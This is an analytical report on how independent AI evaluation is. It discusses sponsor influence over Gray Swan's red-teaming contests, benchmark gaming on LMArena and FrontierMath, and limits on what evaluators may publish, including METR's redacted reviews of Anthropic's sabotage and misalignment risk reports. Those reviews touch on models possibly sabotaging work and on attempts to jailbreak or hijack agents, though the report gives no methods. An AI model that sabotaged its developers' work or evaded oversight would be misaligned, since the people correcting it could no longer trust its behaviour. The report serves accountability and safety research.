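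The published results are somewhat reassuring. Google DeepMind helped to sponsor the October 2026 contest seven months after Gray Swan published Gemini 2.5 Pro's last place, so a bad result did not drive that sponsor away. One of Gray Swan's founders sits on OpenAI's board, yet one version of OpenAI's o3-mini came nineteenth of 22 in the 2025 challenge. FAR.AI, an outside nonprofit, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while it broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. These findings support Gray Swan's rankings only loosely, because the tests concerned help with weapons and cyberattacks, not hijacked agents.

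Rivalry among the sponsors does not protect the public where they want the same things. All of them may prefer anonymity for unreleased models, early access to attack data and secrecy for private contests. Gray Swan also needs their cooperation, because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the company supplies it. This dependence could influence which contests the firm proposes and how it describes the results, even if it never changes a score.

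Gray Swan also has a product to promote, called Cygnet. Its tracker includes a benchmark result for a Cygnet version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose ordinary version was the easiest model to break in the November contest. Gray Swan thus ranks other companies' models, sells protection against the weaknesses it finds, and scores its own version on its own test. Someone outside the firm would need to check a good score for Cygnet.

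AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for organisations embedded in AI companies to have no other significant commercial business with them. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings. The letter does not cover public contests, and there is no sign that Gray Swan's pay depends on its results. Its software sales to AI companies could count as significant other business, depending on the revenue they bring in, which is not public.

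### What sponsors are known to receive

Gray Swan has disclosed more about its sponsors' role than many hosts, but mostly in scattered remarks after the event.

| Control | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The 2025 challenge included unreleased models, and Gray Swan asked vendors to turn off filters in the later contest | Whether a vendor may choose which of its models enters, or withdraw one after a bad start |
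| Access terms | Anthropic proposed the later contest and advised on its design, and Meta helped with the scenarios | Whether any sponsor could reject a scenario or a rule |
| Data | Sponsoring AI companies got all the attacks in 2025, while participating companies got a narrower set in the later contest | What limits, if any, apply to training on the data |
| Publication | Companies had seven models kept anonymous in 2025, and three companies commented on the later paper | Whether a sponsor may delay or block a result, and when the requests for anonymity came |

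The amount each company paid for prizes and for private testing is also unknown. A sponsor that contributes $50,000 to a prize fund and buys nothing else has much less influence than one that also provides a tenth of the firm's income. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its tracker, but it can revise that policy on its own, which it can't do with a contract. The firm could publish the contract clauses that give sponsors rights over models, data and results without revealing any attacks or trade secrets. Ending the tested companies' payments to Gray Swan would do more for its independence, but someone else would then have to fund the prizes.

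## Two benchmark disputes that show the effect of version choice and data ownership

Two benchmark disputes show how much a vendor can gain by choosing which version of its model is tested and by training on the test data. Gray Swan's sponsors may be able to do both. The benchmarks measured capability, meaning how well a model answers, so the companies wanted high scores, whereas a company whose model is red-teamed wants few failures. The disputes are useful here because outsiders could measure the effects of version choice and data ownership, which they can rarely do for red-teaming events.

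### Llama 4's two rankings

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena assumes that each model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ* and beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). It estimates the strengths from the votes and converts them to scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

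In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta praised the model's performance for its cost and in the same sentence gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which ranked second. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality because many models on the site have nearly equal scores, but Meta had advertised the second place.

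LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the site adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped to fifth. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and announced that it was updating its rules, as Willison reported.

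The old rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and the model's full name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven performance elsewhere on services that had not yet set the model up properly. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, but his account fits the two rankings.

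Outsiders could expose the mismatch because they had the released model for comparison. If a model ran only on the vendor's servers, they would need another way to detect a substituted version.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the site's problems went well beyond one model. The paper combined records of 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this.

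"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that vendors could test several unreleased variants on LMArena under aliases and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch, or 43 counting a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had ten between January and March, and academic labs had none. Nobody outside Meta and LMArena has seen the scores of Meta's unpublished variants, so the size of Meta's advantage is unknown.

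A vendor that runs its models on its own computers also receives more of the visitors' questions when it tests more variants. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

To measure how much Chatbot Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different mixtures and compared them with a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy with 30% in its mixture won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the data improved the model on ArenaHard's kind of question but not overall. LMArena objected that an AI judge had scored the answers and that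 the gain might not appear in real visitors' votes. This is a fair caution about the size of the effect, but a vendor with a fifth of the site's data also had far more of it to train on than Singh and colleagues did.

### How the best of ten gets a flattering score

Suppose a vendor enters ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score. Different visitors judge each variant against different opponents, so its measured score will be somewhat too high or too low by chance. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the published score will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the true value.

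| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | If the random error is 5 points | If it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a vendor can gain from ordinary noise alone by picking the best of several scores.

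The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants and put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in their summary of findings, but at about 50 points for twenty in their main text. LMArena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

The gap exists mostly because the two sides counted different things. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena separated random error from real differences between variants, and argued that helping a vendor find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena's 11-point figure corresponds to a random error of about 5 points, as the table shows. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce with thousands of votes. The 100-point figure therefore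 makes sense only if the variants really differ in how well they please voters, as they sometimes do. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1059 and 1097.

LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little to a model's score once it has thousands of votes. But its defence of choosing the best variant depends on customers getting that variant, and with Llama 4 they did not. It also depends on voters' favourite variant being the best model, which is doubtful when formatting and emoticons win votes.

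LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any provider could test as many as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also accused the paper of understating the share of open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. In the paper's current version, downloadable and fully open models together have 38.6%, so the two figures are now close.

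LMArena promised to mark a new model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the vendor had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Fresh votes remove the advantage of picking a variant that scored well by luck, because they are cast after the vendor has chosen. But the threshold is generous, because a vendor testing ten variants already gets about two-thirds of the gain from luck that it would get from testing 50. Singh and colleagues had asked for a stricter rule, with every score published and a cap of, for example, three variants at a time, but LMArena promised neither in its response.

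### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that could take a specialist hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, under secrecy agreements meant to keep the problems out of training data. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The same day, a revised version of the benchmark's paper added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support, which the earlier versions had not mentioned.

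The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the change, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all, and it had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

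Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement. OpenAI had no veto over scores, but for several weeks it controlled whether readers knew who owned the test. Epoch AI accepts part of the blame because the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but it told only some of them.

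Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in the discussion below the post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that anyone could check even a written promise. Other readers pointed out that a ban on training would still let a company test every draft of a model on the problems and keep the best one. This is the same selection as on Chatbot Arena, except that the company can do it in private and as often as it likes. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and there is no evidence that it did.

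The held-out set was meant to settle such doubts. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Under the published terms, however, OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems but not their solutions. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that this broke the promise of a test on unseen problems. Withholding the solutions still helps a good deal, since OpenAI would have to solve 50 very hard problems before it could train on the answers.

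Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI later paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment, signed no secrecy agreement and kept the right to publish any result. Epoch AI published Grok 4's score of 2% on the hardest problems.

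Two difficulties remained after the dispute. Epoch AI's results for OpenAI's models differ from the company's own, and Epoch AI can only list possible reasons. OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time, or the results may differ because OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. Many of the problems also contained mistakes, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 and removed 12 more. These mistakes probably lasted so long partly because the problems were secret and few people could check them, but publishing the problems would have ruined the test.

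### Solved problems without a count of failures

The closest parallel in 2026 is AI companies' announcements that their models have solved open mathematical problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Readers know how many problems a model solved but not how many it tried. Outsiders also cannot use some of the models. For example, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents results from an internal model, though the company consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results.

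Selection does less harm here than on Chatbot Arena, where a lucky score falls when new votes arrive, because a correct proof stays correct however many failures came before it. But readers cannot work out the success rate, so Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance and gave each of five models $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

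First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, also fixed its conditions in advance. In October, it gave five systems 24 hours each on ten problems, and thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The best system solved nine. First Proof published the complete record, including the answers of a system that solved none.

### What carries over to red-teaming

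Version choice works the same way in a safety test, except that the vendor picks the lowest failure rate instead of the highest score. Suppose a vendor has ten builds that all truly fail in 5% of attacks, and privately tests each with 500 attacks. The build with the fewest failures will show a rate of about 3.5%, which the vendor can cite in its system card. With 12,000 attacks on each build, luck would matter less, and the lowest rate would be about 4.7%. But more attacks would not correct for a build with stricter guardrails than the product on sale, or for versions as unequal as those at DEF CON in 2023.

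Chatbot Arena collects votes for as long as a model stays on the site, so the effect of a lucky start fades. Most red-teaming events lack this partial remedy. A week-long contest produces one set of results, and nothing offsets the effect of luck on them unless someone repeats the test.

The lesson about data applies less directly to red-teaming. Memorising the answers to FrontierMath does not make a model better at mathematics, but training on real attacks can also protect users. Keeping all attack data from vendors would therefore defeat much of the purpose of red-teaming. Holding back a share, as Gray Swan did, makes more sense. But once a host uses a held-back attack on a model that runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can record it. To reuse the attack, the host would need a binding promise from the vendor not to keep a copy.

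The case for disclosing funding applies fully to events where volunteers attack a model. Some mathematicians might have declined to write problems had they known the work was for OpenAI, and the volunteers have the same interest in knowing who will own their work.

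## Testing by invitation: the UK institute and the 2026 dispute over what evaluators may publish

Outsiders could expose the mismatch in Llama 4's scores because anyone could download the released model. A tester needs an invitation from the developer to examine a commercial model before its launch or without its usual filters. The UK's AI Security Institute depends on such invitations, as do the private evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit. These testers usually get better access than entrants in public contests, but the company decides whether to admit them and often has a say in what they publish.

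### What the UK institute receives and what the public sees

The UK government set up the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in 2025. No British law makes AI companies submit their models, so the institute tests the models that companies agree to provide. It has typically tested them before public release, as Kelly notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

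Testing by invitation benefits both sides. The institute may find a dangerous flaw that the company's staff missed, while there is still time to fix it, and the company can tell customers that a government has tested its product. But the time for testing can be very short. Charnock and colleagues reported that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

The institute sometimes publishes test results itself. In late 2024, it and its US counterpart published joint reports on pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports came out four weeks and about two weeks, respectively, after the models went on sale, too late for early customers to consider them.

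In other cases the company announces the result, as Anthropic did with the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The company then chooses the wording, and readers who see only its summary cannot tell what it left out.

### Two refusals in one month

Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (9 September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. The decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the leading models. Semafor also reported that Anthropic had just promised "wide-ranging access" to another organisation, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, so Anthropic was choosing its testers rather than rejecting outside testing in general.

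On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Kelly's summary. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

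Neither company replied to Kelly's request for confirmation before his article appeared, so the article gives only the US government's reason. Complying with a request from one's own government also differs from refusing on one's own initiative. It is unclear how free either company felt to say no, since AI companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

If American testers examine a model first and finish early enough, the UK institute can still test it before launch. But these models were already on sale when Politico's story appeared, so any later British test could not affect the decision to release them.

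METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day, according to its list of publications, *Updates*. Anthropic was therefore able to share the model with a private group before launch, while a government institute reportedly had to wait.

Giving American officials the first look would be less worrying if outsiders could see how they test. Semafor reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations on the left and right had written jointly to ask for it. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, an AI centre in the Commerce Department and apparently the successor to CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The department describes a formal line of command, and adding an informal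 one makes political pressure harder to trace, though nobody has shown that it changed a test result.

The UK institute did not lose access permanently. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest "cyber range" the institute had built, a simulated computer network on which testers can measure hacking ability without harming anyone. The result is solid evidence of the models' hacking ability.

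OpenAI had introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and once a model is on sale, the institute can test it as a customer or ask for a version with fewer filters. This result is therefore not evidence that the institute has regained early access. Early access matters most for results like this one, because a company that learns before launch that its model can break into a difficult network can still delay the release or strengthen the filters.

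### What the companies promised in September

While the UK institute was losing access, Anthropic and OpenAI were promising private evaluators more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Both companies also said they would welcome embedded evaluators. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026). That is much earlier than the final days before a launch, when changing a model is expensive.

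Neither phrase settles how much an evaluator may publish. Amodei's promise, as Reuters reported it, covers key findings, so a company could keep it by letting an evaluator publish its conclusion but removing most of the evidence for it. "Editorial independence" sounds broader, but it does not settle who decides whether a fact is confidential, and that decision may determine most of what the public reads.

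Evaluators and their supporters responded quickly. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) described a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for embedding. This was probably the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Huo reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people question the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish can be wrong if its methods are poor.

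Anthropic set out its own criteria for evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants them to be expert and independent, which includes holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Some safety information could help malicious users, it said, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Evaluators would therefore see information the public cannot, then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. All of this was voluntary, whereas some proposed laws would make outside assessment compulsory.

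### The evaluator that Anthropic pays

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, so it is second-party testing. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic conceded in its own announcement that this is not how it should work.

Accenture is so large that it is unlikely to depend financially on Anthropic's fees, so the arrangement may well satisfy Anthropic's criterion. But Accenture could still want to keep Anthropic as a customer. It also has another reason to stay on good terms, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. This is the kind of additional business that the AI Evaluator Forum wanted to rule out.

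AI companies still have practical reasons to pay evaluators. Skilled evaluators need salaries, and few can raise money as METR did, with commitments of about $71 million in six months. A paid contract can also set clear duties and deadlines. Anthropic disclosed the payment and its drawbacks, so readers can take them into account.

How much the payment matters depends on the rest of the contract. If Faculty can publish an unfavorable finding without permission, Anthropic's main influence over it is the prospect of future work. If Anthropic must approve the report first, it controls both the payment and whether the finding is published. Medical researchers have fought over similar clauses in contracts with drug companies.

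### What Reuters found in October

On 13 October Reuters reported that the companies' private negotiations had not matched their public promises. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. According to Stan's account of the report, the companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, about three weeks after the promises. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

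The companies' early position is better supported than the later change, because two people described the position and only one described the change. The phrase "moved on" also leaves the new terms unclear. The change applied to only some of Anthropic's evaluators, and the accounts include no similar change at OpenAI. Companies often ask for more in a negotiation than they expect to get, so the early drafts show what they wanted but may go beyond what they would have insisted on.

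The companies feared that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. One of the people said the negotiators had discussed preventing this by having company staff watch the evaluators work and by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Observers would make leaks harder, but they could also make evaluators and employees more guarded. An engineer who doubts a safety claim may not say so in an interview while a colleague from another department takes notes. Anthropic can protect itself another way because it supplies METR's team with company hardware. A company can usually record which files someone opens on its own computers without sitting in on conversations.

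The limit on working at two companies would do less harm if it applied only to individuals, because a ban on whole organisations could prevent useful comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month. METR also published a study of OpenAI's internal safety systems on 22 October, a week before its long assessment at Anthropic ended. Few groups have the skills for this work, and a strict ban would let each company reserve one of them.

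A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information a company considers most valuable can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, if a new training method makes a model much more capable, rivals would want to know how it works, and so would anyone trying to estimate how dangerous the next model will be.

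### How the companies answered

Anthropic told Reuters the description did not fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. Firms new to Anthropic need its approval to release a report while they are still getting to know its models, Stan reported. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

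Anthropic is reasonably concerned that an evaluator unfamiliar with a model could mistake a fault in its own test for a fault in the product, and a false alarm about a dangerous ability could do real harm. But Anthropic could deal with mistakes by commenting on a draft and publishing a reply if the evaluator disagreed. A right to sign off also lets the company stop an accurate report, which is the editorial control Amodei had said evaluators should be free of.

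The exception also applies where independence is probably weakest, because a new evaluator has no reputation to protect it in a dispute with its host and will often hope for more work. Anthropic described the right as meant for a learning period. The right would be easier to accept if the contract ended it on a set date or after a set number of reports. It is unclear whether the right covers Faculty.

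OpenAI's practice is formally less restrictive because the company removes details rather than approving conclusions. How restrictive it is in practice depends largely on what counts as a large cut. Evaluators who may mention only large cuts might have to stay silent about the removal of a single number, which can matter more than ten pages of background.

| Arrangement | What the company may do before publication | What the evaluator may tell readers |
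|---|---|---|
| New firms at Anthropic | Review the report and sign it off | Not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Usually remove confidential details | When OpenAI has made large cuts |

METR's terms also qualify Anthropic's reply that evaluators decide what to publish. METR was clearly one of those evaluators, since it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year. Yet Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November reports, which let the company limit how much evidence METR showed for the conclusions it was free to reach.

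### How METR came to work inside Anthropic

METR's access grew over about a year. For its first review, in October 2025, Anthropic gave it redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR (2025) then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, which led Anthropic to revise its report and METR to revise its review several times. This helped correct weak arguments before publication, but it also meant that readers saw the company's case only after its reviewer had helped improve it.

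METR again worked from an unredacted version of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March. The review covered the redactions as well as Anthropic's argument. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on a different report, listed the private material METR had used, including five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had informed its conclusions.

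On 15 October 2026, two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An assessment based on private interviews and internal data is hard for others to repeat. EconoTimes also reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

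### The October review

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers from its models. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. METR reviewed the misalignment section and published its review on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

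The public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR had read. Without revealing them, METR told readers that these examples had given it a lower opinion of one of Anthropic's safeguards than the public evidence would support. Readers could therefore tell that the missing material was unfavourable, which they could not have known just from learning that Anthropic had removed something.

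### The November assessment

METR's next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, involved unusually deep access and unusually heavy redaction. The question matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

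METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Adan and colleagues would count this free use as only partly METR's own resource, but it is a much weaker incentive than a fee.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, opens with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

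Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". For those who worry that AI is already advancing too fast to control, this is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing a method that doubles the speed of research could help every rival adopt it. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive shaped them.

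Much of the analysis was made public. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

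METR also published results that made the estimate look less certain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Outsiders can do much less to check METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Because that evidence is redacted, outsiders can't find out whether they would have interpreted it differently.

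To limit this problem, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and notes in the text covered every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

### What private access revealed about a public claim

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered another section of the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had the same publication rights as in the longer assessment, and it described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

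METR had read the private version of the August report, which differed significantly from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

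Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to two. Exposing this took someone who could read both versions and was free to describe the difference, which no contest or benchmark would have done. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR's review include the private wording, which it could apparently have removed under its right to redact any non-public information.

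### When a redacted report is still useful

A redacted report is most useful when the evaluator controls the conclusion. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which is good evidence that the right to redact had not become a veto. If a company can also withhold approval of the conclusion, a favourable report deserves little more weight than the company's own word, because an unfavourable one might never have been published.

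It also helps if the public part of a report supports some of the conclusion by itself. METR's published range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wide, but readers can see that nearly every analysis pointed to at least some acceleration. Without the redacted evidence, they lose precision and much of the explanation for the speed-up, but they can still debate the published results. If the report had said only "about twice as fast", readers would have had to take the conclusion entirely on trust.

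Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treated the findings in METR's redacted report as confirmation that AI might soon improve itself with little human help, and wrote that the report had led many people to expect this sooner. He regretted the redactions. His reading may be right, but part of it relies on METR's judgement of evidence that he could not inspect. Other commentators who accept the same report do not provide separate confirmation.

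When evidence is private or redacted, readers have to rely heavily on the evaluator's reputation. METR publishes its uncertainties, and most but not all of the staff who worked on the November assessment judged that the rate had probably doubled, as Brinsa notes. Reporting that the staff were not unanimous is a small sign of candour. Readers would have much less reason to believe a new evaluator with the same private evidence and the same redactions.

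### What a disclosed redaction tells a reader

Readers who see a notice of redaction learn that relevant material exists and that somebody decided to withhold it. How suspicious they should be depends on what the company normally redacts. In a hypothetical example, 20% of evaluators' reports rest on seriously worrying evidence. If the company redacts 60% of reports whether or not they are worrying, a redacted report still has a 20% chance of being worrying, the same as any other report.

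If the company makes redactions in 90% of the worrying reports and 30% of the others, the chance that a report is worrying rises to 43% if it has redactions and falls to about 3% if it has none. Readers do not know which policy a company follows, so they can only guess at the chance from a notice of redactions alone. If nobody discloses the redactions, readers have no basis even for a guess.

An evaluator can remove most of this uncertainty by stating whether the missing evidence made the risk look higher or lower, and whether the conclusion would have changed without it. METR's October review did this for the examples that lowered its opinion of a safeguard. Such a statement reveals very little to a competitor, so a company can hardly object to it on trade-secret grounds. It also poses little danger to the public, as long as it does not point attackers to a particular weakness.

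The opposite statement is useful too. In its report on four companies, METR said that, apart from the cases it noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers could then focus on those exceptions instead of wondering about every redaction.

Even the best notice covers only what the evaluator saw, not documents the company never shared. METR acknowledged after its 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the process. Employee-like access should make such gaming harder, because a team that can search internal systems for eleven weeks does not have to rely on the files the company chooses to send. Evaluators would also help readers by listing the information requests that the company refused.

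## Company-sponsored drug trials: what sponsorship changed and which remedies worked

Readers of METR's redacted reports cannot compare them with the full evidence. In medicine, researchers have often made this comparison, because drug companies must give regulators results that they can leave out of journal articles. Drug trials are therefore a well-documented case of companies testing their own products, and journals and governments have spent more than twenty years trying to make the published results more reliable.

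### How a company tests its own drug

A clinical trial usually assigns patients at random to a new drug or to a comparator, which is either an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill). In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) reports that industry funds an estimated 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Few organizations could afford to spend that much testing a drug they do not sell.

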